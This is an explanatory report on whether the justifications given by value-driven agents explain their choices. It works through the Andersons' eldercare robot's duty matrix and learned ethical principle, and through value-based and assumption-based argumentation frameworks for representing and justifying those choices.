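# Do the justifications of value-driven agents explain what they do?

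## What is a value-driven agent, and how does it choose?

A value-driven agent is an autonomous agent that chooses its actions by ethical preference. At each moment, it ranks the actions open to it by how far each would satisfy or violate a set of duties, such as preventing harm or respecting a person's autonomy, and then takes the highest-ranked action. The idea comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical considerations into machines. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a well-documented example, a robot for the care of elderly people, both as a simulation and as a physical machine.

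Suppose a patient is due to take her medication. The robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The robot now warns her that it will notify an overseer, perhaps a nurse, if she keeps refusing. Her daughter asks why it gave the warning.

The daughter may want to know how the choice came about, including what the robot had registered, what it computed from that, and why the result was a warning rather than a call to the nurse. She may want to know which reason the robot acted on, such as preventing harm to her mother or keeping a commitment to the doctor. Or she may want to know whether it was right to warn her mother. People ask all three questions with the word "why", and a good answer to one can be useless for another. A printout of every number in the robot's memory would show how the warning came about, but not whether it was right. The reply that preventing harm matters more than a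 small intrusion defends the warning, but it would defend it equally well if the robot had picked the warning at random.

A *justification* is an account of why a decision was right, or at least acceptable, by some standard. An *explanation* is an account of why or how the decision actually came about. It covers both the workings that led to the decision and the operative reason, which is the reason the agent acted on. An operative reason can be a poor one. For example, a nurse who threatens to report a patient because he has irritated her acts on her irritation, even if a better nurse would have given the same warning for the patient's sake. Philosophers draw finer distinctions, but these rough definitions are enough for a first look at the robot.

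### From perceptions to duty values

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out the robot's decision procedure formally, with the numbers it uses. The robot first reduces the data from its sensors and initial input to ten true-or-false perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning. In the daughter's case, four are true: it is time for the medication, the robot has reminded the patient, she has refused, and the battery is full. Liao and colleagues call this situation S1.

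The robot chooses among six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient about a medication (which includes fetching it), or engage a patient who has not moved for some time. It can also warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, or notify the overseer, which is meant for a patient who has not responded well to a warning. When nothing else needs doing, it can go back to a position from which it looks for tasks.

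Each action bears on seven duties: to honour commitments, to maintain readiness, to minimise harm to the patient, to maximise good to the patient, to minimise non-interaction, to respect autonomy and to prevent persistent immobility. All seven are *prima facie* duties, which bind unless another duty overrides them. The designers took this notion from the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 book *The Right and the Good*. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain why they prefer Ross's approach to theories with one absolute duty. They argue that utilitarianism, which judges acts entirely by their consequences, has exceptions, and that so does Kant's categorical imperative, which looks to something other than consequences. Ross's approach has room for both kinds of consideration.

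These duties can conflict. The robot cannot both accept the patient's refusal and protect her from its effects, and Ross's followers never supplied a rule for settling such conflicts. They held that in a particular case it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail. Intuition may be enough for a person, but a robot needs a rule, so the Andersons propose to collect cases in which ethicists find the answer obvious and derive the rule from them.

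Before it can apply any rule, the robot needs to know how far each action would satisfy or violate each duty at that moment. An earlier prototype, on a small humanoid robot called Nao, worked this out from figures that an overseer had entered: the time for the medication, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the number of hours until that harm would set in, and the corresponding figures for the good the medication would do. The duty values then rose or fell as the hours passed. The later robot uses a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the ten perceptions, to assign a whole number to each pairing of an action with a duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty (1 for some satisfaction, 2 for much), a negative number means that it violates the duty, and zero means that it does neither. The tree also has an ethical source, since the designers derived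 it from example situations for which the project's ethicist had supplied the right values.

The resulting table is the action matrix. The matrix for S1, shown below, has a column for each action and a row for each duty.

| | charge | remind | engage | warn | notify | seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
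| Minimise harm | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Maximise good | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only warning and notifying do anything about harm, and both intrude on the patient's autonomy, notifying more than warning. Seeking a task is the only action with a positive value for doing good. Adding up each column and taking the highest total would not settle the choice, because warning, charging and seeking a task tie at -1. Giving the duties different weights would break this tie, but it would not work in general. The Andersons report an earlier formal proof that linear weights cannot capture how the duties interact in their cases. How much one duty matters may depend on the values of the others.

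### The ten clauses and the sort

The robot therefore compares actions two at a time, using a learned rule that the designers call the principle. The principle has ten clauses, each a row of seven lower bounds, one per duty. To compare two actions, the robot subtracts the second action's duty values from the first's. The first action is ethically preferable to the second if all seven differences are at least as large as the corresponding bounds in at least one clause.

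| | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | -1 | -4 | -4 | -2 | -4 | -4 | 2 |
| u2 | -1 | -4 | -4 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | -3 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | -3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | -3 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
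| u7 | -1 | -4 | 1 | -2 | -4 | -4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | -3 | 0 | -2 | -4 | -4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | -1 | -4 | 1 | -1 | -4 | -4 | -1 |

A positive bound requires the first action to do better than the second on that duty by at least that amount, while a negative bound allows it to do worse by up to that amount. A bound of -4 allows any difference, because duty values range at most from -2 to 2 and so no difference can fall below -4.

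The matrix gives (0, 0, 1, -1, 0, -1, 0) for warning and (0, 1, -1, -1, 0, 0, 0) for charging, and clause u7 determines the choice between them.

| | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| charge | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
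| difference | 0 | -1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| bound in u7 | -1 | -4 | 1 | -2 | -4 | -4 | 0 |

Every difference meets its lower bound in u7. The only advantage u7 requires is at least 1 on minimising harm, and warning has an advantage of 2. Warning is worse than charging on readiness and autonomy, but u7 sets no effective limit on either, so warning would still be preferred if it intruded on autonomy much more. In the opposite direction, the difference is (0, 1, -2, 0, 0, 1, 0), which fails all ten clauses, so charging does not precede warning. The difference in favour of warning also satisfies u10, which requires the same advantage on harm and has slightly different tolerances elsewhere. Either clause would be enough to support the preference for warning.

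Autonomy does matter in the comparison between warning and notifying. Warning violates autonomy by one degree less than notifying does, and the two actions have the same values for every other duty. The difference is therefore (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which satisfies u5.

An ordinary sorting routine, using the principle as its comparison function, puts all six actions in order. In S1 the result is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. According to Liao and colleagues, clause u5 puts warning before notifying, u7 puts notifying before seeking a task, and u4 puts seeking a task before charging. They cite both u5 and u8 for charging before engaging, but only u5 applies, because u8 requires an advantage on honouring commitments and the two actions are level there. This error does not affect the order. Both clauses do hold for engaging before reminding. In each of the fifteen possible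 pairs, one action is preferable to the other and not the reverse, and warning is the unique winner. In other situations, one clause may favour action A over action B while another favours B over A. The principle then makes neither preferable to the other, and more than one action may be eligible for first place.

A different situation shows how much the robot's choice depends on the matrix. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz on the same robot, shows a matrix in which reminding satisfies the duty to honour commitments by one degree and every other action violates it by one. There the robot chooses to remind. The ten clauses above also select reminding. Its two-degree lead on commitments is enough to satisfy u8 against each of the five alternatives, and no clause can favour an alternative because none allows a loss of more than one degree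 on that duty. In S1, reminding violates the duty to honour commitments and comes last.

### Where the principle comes from

The ten clauses come from GenEth, a program the Andersons developed (Anderson and Anderson 2014). It derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. A case consists of two possible actions, the degrees to which each satisfies or violates the relevant duties, and the ethicists' agreed verdict on which action is preferable.

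Anderson and Anderson give a small example in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* with two duties, to minimise harm and to respect autonomy. A patient refuses medication that she needs. Not notifying the overseer violates the duty to minimise harm by one degree and satisfies the duty to respect autonomy by one, so its values are (-1, 1). Notifying has the opposite values, (1, -1). Ethicists prefer notifying in this case, so the program subtracts the values of not notifying from those of notifying, which gives (1, -1) - (-1, 1) = (2, -2). This difference is a positive case, meaning that the principle must hold for it. Swapping the two actions gives the negative case (-2, 2), for which the principle must not hold.

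GenEth learns from such pairs by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule true of every positive case and no negative one. The search starts from the most permissive rule, with every lower bound at its minimum, so that any action counts as preferable to any other. The program then raises the bounds step by step until the rule covers no negative cases. If the rule now misses some positive cases, the program adds a new clause with its bounds at the minimum and raises them until the clause covers at least one of the remaining positive cases and no negative ones. It stops when the clauses together cover all the positive cases.

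*GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program by Anderson and Anderson, shows how the bounds move in the simplest setting, one duty with values from -1 to 1. The positive case has a difference of 2 and the negative case a difference of -2. A bound of -2 admits both. Raising it to -1 excludes the negative case and still admits the positive one, so the program could stop there. But a bound of -1 also admits a difference of 0, so an action would count as preferable to another with the same value. If such ties are added as negative cases, the bound has to rise to 1. The designers use this example to show that the principle's verdicts on untested cases are provisional, because the rule is only as strict as the negative cases so far require.

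The eldercare principle has the same kind of slack. Clause u5 allows a loss of one degree on readiness and requires no gain anywhere, so an action that is slightly worse on readiness and equal on everything else would count as preferable. The designers describe the preference relation as transitive, as a sorting routine requires, but u5 can break transitivity because it allows two successive losses of one degree but not a single loss of two. This does not change the order in S1. It does mean that the clauses summarize the training cases and that some of their bounds are arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to read each bound as a considered moral judgement.

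The duties themselves also come from the exchange between the program and the ethicist. In the medication example, the ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will come to harm without the medication and notifying is right. The worse action involves harm, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise it. In the next case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that it is right not to notify. Because the better action lacks this benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit. But the preferred action does worse on that duty, the only one relevant to the case, so the program prompts the ethicist for another feature that would explain the verdict. The ethicist names respect for the patient's autonomy.

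A third case has the same structure, except that the medication would relieve debilitating symptoms, and the verdict changes to notifying. This contradicts the previous case, because the values entered so far make the two cases ethically identical, and identical cases cannot have opposite verdicts. GenEth therefore requires the ethicist to revise a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from -2 to 2, which removes the contradiction. The principle now has three clauses. One action is preferable to the other if it is at least one degree better on harm; at least three degrees better on benefit; or no more than one degree worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy. A fourth case, in which the patient does not answer at all, requires adding a duty concerning interaction.

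This method depends on ethicists agreeing. Its designers think ethicists are more likely to agree about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, and they hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists are genuinely divided. A critic may doubt that a handful of agreed verdicts amounts to a consensus in ethics. But the method does make the source of a disagreement easier to identify, because two ethicists who disagree about a case must differ over which features are present, to what degree, or how much each counts.

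### Testing the principle on ethicists

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, based on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The test reported in the 2014 paper had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains for which GenEth had produced a principle: medication reminding, reconsidering treatment after a patient has declined it, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and the rest were new to it. Five ethicists answered all 28 questions.

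Of the 140 answers, 123 agreed with the system, or about 88 per cent. One ethicist agreed on every question, two disagreed on three each, one on four and one on seven. All five agreed with the system on 17 of the dilemmas, and a majority agreed on the other 11. Most of the disagreements were in the domain of treatment decisions, where a health worker must decide whether to try once more to change a patient's mind. The designers say this is also the domain where people are least likely to use an autonomous system.

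The figure is somewhat inflated. The ethicist with the perfect score belonged to the project, and the designers themselves say that this person's agreement on the training cases was to be expected. Without that person the rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. More than half of the questions came from the training set, on which the principle is correct by construction, so a disagreement there shows only that an outside ethicist rejects the verdict the program had been given. The test was also small, with 28 questions over four domains, an average of seven each. The result is still respectable evidence that most ethicists would accept the answers the learned principles give. But it concerns only the four principles tested, and the ten-clause eldercare principle was not one of them, although medication reminding overlaps with it. The test also bears on only one of the daughter's questions,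 whether the choice was right, because a machine that reached the same answers in a quite different way would get the same score.

### What the designers claim for the clauses

The designers' statements on the other two questions support different answers. Liao and colleagues concede that the existing version of the agent "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken", because too much of its knowledge is implicit: the link from perceptions to duty values in the tree, the clauses used in each comparison, and the cases the clauses came from. They try to fix this by translating the choice into a set of arguments, but leave the relation between the clauses and the training cases for future work.

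The Andersons had been more confident in 2014. They chose inductive logic programming partly for what they call its explanatory power. They contrasted it with support vector machines, a statistical method that also handles non-linear data but whose models explain almost nothing. GenEth keeps a database that links each case to the clause that covers it, so a user can call up all the cases that a given clause covers. On this basis, the Andersons claim that when a system selects an action, one can determine which clauses were "instrumental in its selection" and use them to explain why it chose that action over the others. The cases and their origin can also support the selected action by analogy, as earlier dilemmas of the same kind on which ethicists have agreed. If the claim is right, u7 explains to the daughter why the robot warned her mother instead of going to charge its battery, and the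 ethicists' verdicts behind u7 give her grounds for thinking that it chose well.

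## How can an argumentation framework represent values?

Liao and colleagues' plan to turn the robot's choice into arguments relies on formal argumentation, the study of which arguments a reasoner can accept together when some of them conflict. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Most of the field builds on this definition. It leaves out everything else about an argument, including its wording, its premises and the value it appeals to, so later authors had to add values.

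### Arguments and attacks

Dung's running example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker blames the other government for blocking negotiations by not recognising the first speaker's government (argument i1). The second speaker replies that the lack of recognition is mutual (a). The first speaker answers that the other government is a terrorist government (i2), which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. Arguments i1 and a attack each other, i2 attacks a, and nothing attacks i2.

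The table gives Dung's main definitions and the sets that meet them in this example.

| Kind of set | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No member attacks a member | the empty set, {i1}, {a}, {i2}, {i1, i2} |
| Admissible | Conflict-free, and the set attacks every attacker of its members | the empty set, {i1}, {i2}, {i1, i2} |
| Preferred | Admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it | {i1, i2} |
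| Stable | Conflict-free, and the set attacks every argument outside it | {i1, i2} |
| Grounded | Start with the arguments that nothing attacks, and keep adding every argument whose attackers the set already attacks | {i1, i2} |

The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because i2 attacks a and a does not attack i2. The grounded set is {i1, i2}. It starts with i2, which nothing attacks. Since i2 attacks a, the only attacker of i1, i1 can then join the set.

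Preferred, stable and grounded sets are all *extensions*, and in this example they coincide. They differ if the first speaker never mentions terrorism, which leaves only i1 and a, each attacking the other. {i1} and {a} are then both preferred and both stable, but the grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. A cautious reasoner would accept neither argument, while a bolder one could accept either. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable one. If a framework's only argument attacks itself, the only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable because it does not attack the argument outside it.

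### Ranking the values

When a framework has two preferred extensions, Dung's definitions provide no basis for choosing between them. That may be appropriate for a question of fact, which only more evidence could settle. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of taxes, which some people want to raise for the sake of equality and others want to lower for the sake of enterprise. Both groups may agree about the effects of each policy and think equality and enterprise are both good, and differ only over which matters more.

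Bench-Capon follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether an argument persuades depends on the audience it addresses. He adds three things to Dung's framework: a set of values, a function val that gives each argument the one value it promotes or defends, and a set of audiences. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. Whether an attack succeeds now depends on the audience:

x defeats y for an audience if and only if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x).

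An attack therefore fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* gives the example of Sarah, who cannot go on holiday if she buys a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car. Someone who loves cars would give up the holiday.

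To find what an audience accepts, one deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's definitions to the rest. This usually gives a single answer. Suppose x promotes the value red, y and z both promote blue, and the attacks run in a circle from x to y to z and back to x. Without values, the only admissible set is the empty set. For an audience that ranks red above blue, z's attack on x fails, so x stands and defeats y, and the audience accepts x and z. For an audience that ranks blue above red, x's attack on y fails, so y stands and defeats z, the only attacker of x, and the audience accepts x and y. A strict ranking breaks any circle of attacks that involves more than one value, because somewhere in the circle an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. Bench-Capon proves that if every circle of attacks involves more than one value, each audience has exactly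 one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

In the example, x belongs to the extension whichever value ranks higher. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, and *indefensible* if none does. Objective acceptability covers every ranking of the listed values, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the list, on which arguments to consider and on which of them attack which. Checking every ranking can also be slow. Seven values, as many as the robot has duties, have 5,040 possible strict rankings. Working out what one audience accepts is quicker, and an agent that only has to make its own choice needs no more than that.

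### Building arguments for actions

An agent also needs a way to produce arguments with values attached. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney use an argument scheme, a pattern for arguments that hold unless someone raises a good objection. They start from a scheme by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which an agent ought to perform an action if it is sufficient to achieve the agent's goal. They find "goal" ambiguous because it can mean the direct result of the action, the state of affairs the agent wanted that result for, or the value that makes this state of affairs worth wanting.

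Their own scheme therefore has five parts. In certain *circumstances*, an agent should perform an *action*, because its *result* will achieve a *goal* and so promote a *value*. Bench-Capon's main example, from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, illustrates the scheme. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin in an accident and is about to fall into a coma (circumstances). He should enter the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and use some of her insulin (action). He will then have insulin in his body (result) and survive (goal), which promotes life (value).

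Anyone can challenge such an argument with *critical questions*, of which Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen. Some concern whether the circumstances, action, result and goal are possible, and the others fall into a few main kinds.

| What the question challenges | Critical question | In Hal's case |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Are they as the argument describes them? | Has Hal really lost his insulin? |
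| Result and goal | Will the action have this result, and will the result achieve the goal? | Is Carla's insulin suitable for him? |
| Value | Does the goal promote the value, and is the value a legitimate one? | Does his survival promote life? |
| Alternatives | Could another action achieve the same result or goal, or promote the same value? | Could an ambulance reach him in time? |
| Side effects | Does the action demote this value or another one? | Does he endanger Carla, or infringe her property rights? |
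| Lost opportunities | Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | Was he about to help someone else? |
| Other agents | Could what others do lead to a different result? | Could Carla come home and stop him? |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, which covers agents whose results depend on one another, divides objections into those against an argument's soundness and those against the desirability of the action. Whether Hal has lost his insulin is a question of soundness, and ranking values can't settle it. Whether saving his life outweighs Carla's property rights is a question of desirability, and two well-informed people can answer it differently without either being irrational. This contrast comes from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, but people act to make the world fit what they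 want, and they may want different things.

An agent can choose its actions this way as well as defend them. It needs a model of the possible situations, the actions that lead from one to another, and the values each step promotes or demotes. It works out its current situation and what others may do, generates the arguments for and against each action, and uses its ranking of the values to decide. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. He cannot leave the dog alone with the chicken, or the chicken with the seeds. He cares most about keeping the chicken and the seeds, then about making progress, and least about the dog's company. He takes the chicken first, since any other step would lose him something or make no progress. Later he could take either the dog or the seeds, and a standard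 search program would find a solution either way. He takes the dog because both crossings make progress but only this one gives him company.

If an agent chose by this procedure, the answer "for the company" would both explain and justify its choice. The same answer would justify the choice but not explain it if the agent were a search program that happened to try the dog first.

### Hal, Carla and two routes to one conclusion

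Hal's case is a dispute over whether he may take the insulin and whether he must then compensate Carla. Coleman's version has three arguments. The law professor George Christie, who does not want to insist on compensation, adds a fourth. Bench-Capon labels the arguments with letters, but this report gives them names for ease of reading.

| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hal may take the insulin, because a person may use another's property to save their own life. | life | – |
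| Infringement | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. | property | Necessity |
| Compensation | If Hal compensates Carla, he does not infringe her rights. | property | Infringement |
| Poverty | No one should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he could not pay, and he need not pay even if he can. | life | Compensation |

Two more arguments are added later. *Danger*, the argument that Hal is putting Carla's life at risk, is based on the value of life and attacks Necessity. Compensation attacks Danger, since proper compensation would keep Carla safe. So does *Supply*, the argument that Carla has plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because rejecting a fact for the sake of something valued more would be wishful thinking. The table shows which arguments are in the preferred extension at each stage,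 worked out from his definitions.

| Arguments considered | Without values | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman's three | Necessity, Compensation | Necessity, Compensation | Necessity, Compensation |
| With Poverty | Infringement, Poverty | Necessity, Infringement, Poverty | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty |
| With Poverty and Danger | Infringement, Poverty, Danger | Infringement, Poverty, Danger | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty |
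| With Poverty, Danger and Supply | Infringement, Poverty, Supply | Necessity, Infringement, Poverty, Supply | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty, Supply |

In Coleman's version, every audience agrees that Hal may take the insulin and must compensate Carla. Adding Poverty makes Dung's framework reject Necessity, because Poverty defeats Compensation, the only argument that attacked Infringement. With values, Necessity is accepted again under either ranking, but for different reasons. An audience that ranks life first accepts that Hal infringes Carla's rights but still lets him take the insulin, because an argument from property cannot defeat one from life. If property ranks first, Infringement would be strong enough to defeat Necessity, but Compensation defeats Infringement. Hal may then take the insulin because paying Carla means that he does her no wrong.

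A defender of compensation might attack Poverty with the argument that poverty is no excuse for theft, but this would not change which audiences accept Compensation. The new argument appeals to property, so it fails for an audience that puts life first, and Poverty's attack on Compensation already fails for an audience that puts property first. Danger has more effect because it appeals to life, as Necessity does. Once Danger is added, only an audience that puts property first accepts Necessity. Adding Supply makes every audience accept Necessity again. If no one knows how much insulin Carla has, however, the claims that she has plenty and that she is short of it attack each other. An opponent who puts life first can then reject Necessity by choosing to believe that she is short of insulin.

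Suppose that a machine in Hal's position has Coleman's three arguments and Poverty available, and it takes the insulin. Asked why, it could answer that it needed the insulin to stay alive and that the objection from property does not defeat this reason. Every audience accepts this conclusion, so the answer is as good a justification as the framework can provide. But it doesn't show whether the machine was willing to override Carla's rights or took the insulin only because compensation would respect them. The difference matters because a machine willing to override her rights need not compensate her. Only the machine's own ranking can show which reason it acted on, and only if it chose by working through these arguments. The agent that Atkinson and colleagues describe would meet this condition, because it selects its actions from the arguments it accepts under its own ranking.

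The gap can be wider when a speaker sets out to persuade. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the person being persuaded then determines the ranking of values, since people accept an argument only if it succeeds on their own values. The arguments that convinced the speaker may therefore be useless, and the speaker may have to look for others. An agent that adapts its defence to each listener in this way can give all of them a sound justification without ever revealing the reason it acted on.

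### Several values, degrees and the source of the ranking

Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument exactly one value, although most actions affect several. The scheme partly makes up for this, because further values can enter as separate arguments about side effects. But each attack still compares only two values, so several lesser values cannot together outweigh a greater one. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the framework to let one argument promote several values. Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in *Practical reasoning using values*, do something similar for plans. Their example is a policy-maker who wants farmers to use water better. Subsidising fertiliser promotes economic development and workers' well-being, while controlling its use promotes environmental protection. The agent compares plans using a hierarchy of values,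 which need not rank every pair and does not assume that the values share a common measure.

Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, object instead that the link between a whole argument and its value is "opaque", and they attach values to the individual propositions from which an agent builds its arguments. Each agent has a profile of how much each value matters to it, and accepts a proposition only if the proposition scores high enough on every value. In their coffee analogy, someone who cares little about taste will drink good or bad coffee, while someone who cares a great deal will refuse bad coffee. On this account, before any argument begins, an agent's values have already determined which premises it is prepared to use. Two agents with different profiles can accept the same proposition, so shared premises are not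 evidence of shared values.

A plain ranking also leaves out degree. If life ranks above property, no argument from property can defeat an argument from life, however small the benefit to life and however great the loss of property. This would be a serious limitation for an agent like the robot, whose clauses depend on how far two actions differ on each duty. Teze and colleagues do not remove it, since their example treats each of the three values as either satisfactorily met or not. Atkinson and colleagues had already included a number from -1 to 1 for how far satisfying a desire promotes a value, but in the main forms of their attacks only the number's sign matters.

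Degrees play a larger part in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's treatment of the Ultimatum Game. One player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A smaller offer, if accepted, promotes the proposer's money to a greater degree. An accepted offer may also promote or demote generosity, equality and each player's contentment. Atkinson and Bench-Capon weight these effects by the probability that the other player will accept or refuse, so the proposer does not have to assume one response. They use this to make sense of experiments in which people offered about 40 per cent on average, far more than a player interested only in money would offer.

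*Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) replaces declared orderings with numbers. An earlier model of Zurek's required a designer to state which was preferable for many pairs of situations and sets of values, and the number of these statements could exceed the number of values, actions and situations combined. The new model assigns each situation a level for how much it promotes each value, assigns each value a weight, and calculates the comparisons. For some values, a device can derive the level from a physical measurement such as its battery charge. Zurek and Mokkas admit that whether levels and weights are easier to obtain than orderings is still an open question. The weights also bring back the difficulty that the Andersons had with linear weights.

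None of this explains why an audience has the ranking it has. In Bench-Capon's framework an audience is a ranking without reasons for it, just as Dung's framework leaves out what the arguments are about. Some replies let people argue about the values themselves. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, breaks a value down into more concrete aspects. Two people who are buying a house may both value fun, but one means living near the centre of town and the other living close to nature. Each can then argue that an aspect contributes to the value, or that the other person has overlooked something, such as the noise downtown. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) provides a formal language for arguing about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a given value. Both proposals let people challenge the link between actions and values. But people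 who agree on what fun is and on which house offers more of it can still disagree about how much fun should count against cost.

*Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) uses a framework in which an argument can attack an attack as well as another argument. In Hal's case, the claim that life matters more than property could then be an argument against the attack of Infringement on Necessity, and an opponent could dispute it like any other argument. The paper uses such frameworks to represent norms, with attacks on attacks as a natural way to express exceptions. If a norm exists to serve certain values, an agent that knows those values can also work out when breaking the norm would serve them better than keeping it. The paper also suggests that promoting a value can mean fulfilling a need, and it draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy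 of needs. This offers a reason for putting life before property, since survival is among the most basic needs in the hierarchy. A critic can still ask why the order in which people feel their needs should determine which value ought to prevail, and any answer would have to appeal to some further standard.

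## How is the robot's choice turned into arguments that justify it?

A plain ranking of values doesn't show how much an action serves or violates each value, and the robot's principle depends on those degrees. Liao and colleagues therefore don't use a ranking, and instead include an action's whole column of duty values in the premises of an argument. They make similar criticisms of a 2018 method by Serramia and colleagues, which chooses norms by the moral values they serve. They say it assumes a complete order of values, ignores actions that violate a value, and does not distinguish serving a value slightly from serving it well. Liao and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in *AI and Ethics* in 2020.

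### Assumption-based argumentation

Dung's arguments have no inner structure, whereas assumption-based argumentation (ABA) builds arguments from rules and assumptions. A rule derives one sentence from others, or from nothing if it states a fact. An assumption is a sentence that a reasoner may adopt without deriving it, and each assumption has a *contrary*, a sentence that counts against it. A deduction is a tree with the claim at its root. Each derived sentence has the premises of the rule that yields it directly below it, and every branch ends in an assumption or a fact. An argument is a deduction that rests on a set of assumptions, written {a, b} ⊢ c when c follows from a and b by the rules. One argument attacks another if and only if its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

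Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one rule, Nixon is a pacifist if he is a Quaker and the generalisation about Quakers is assumed to hold for him. The contrary of this assumption is that he is not a pacifist. The rule for Republicans has the same form but the opposite conclusion, so each argument's conclusion is the contrary of the other's assumption, and the two arguments attack each other.

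### Rules for actions and for the principle

The robot's assumptions concern the columns of the action matrix. The column for warning in situation S1 is written v(warn). As an assumption, v(warn) means that the ethical consequences in that column are acceptable. Its contrary, ¬v(warn), means that they are not.

Two kinds of rule connect the columns to actions and to one another:

- An *action rule* has the form α ← v(α). The robot should perform action α if α's consequences are acceptable.
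- A *principle rule* has the form ¬v(β) ← u, v(α). If clause u and the consequences of α are acceptable, the consequences of β are not. Such a rule exists whenever α meets the bounds of u in a comparison with β.

A program can generate these rules from the matrix and the clauses each time the situation changes, so the robot's designers do not write them in advance.

Liao and colleagues restrict the construction in two ways. They produce action rules only for actions that satisfy at least one duty because, they argue, any other action must be less preferable. If no action satisfies a duty, every action gets a rule. They also treat only the columns as assumptions, "for simplicity", although they first describe the clauses as open to attack too. Someone who thinks u7 is a bad rule therefore cannot challenge it within the framework.

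### The arguments in S1

Charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task each satisfy some duty in S1, so they get action rules. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty in S1, so they get no action rules. The four action rules and the six principle rules that Liao and colleagues list produce ten arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | v(charge) | charge | – |
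| X2 | v(warn) | warn | – |
| X3 | v(notify) | notify | – |
| X4 | v(seek task) | seek task | – |
| X5 | u7, v(warn) | ¬v(charge) | X1 |
| X6 | u7, v(notify) | ¬v(charge) | X1 |
| X7 | u4, v(seek task) | ¬v(charge) | X1 |
| X8 | u5, v(warn) | ¬v(notify) | X3, X6, X10 |
| X9 | u7, v(warn) | ¬v(seek task) | X4, X7 |
| X10 | u7, v(notify) | ¬v(seek task) | X4, X7 |

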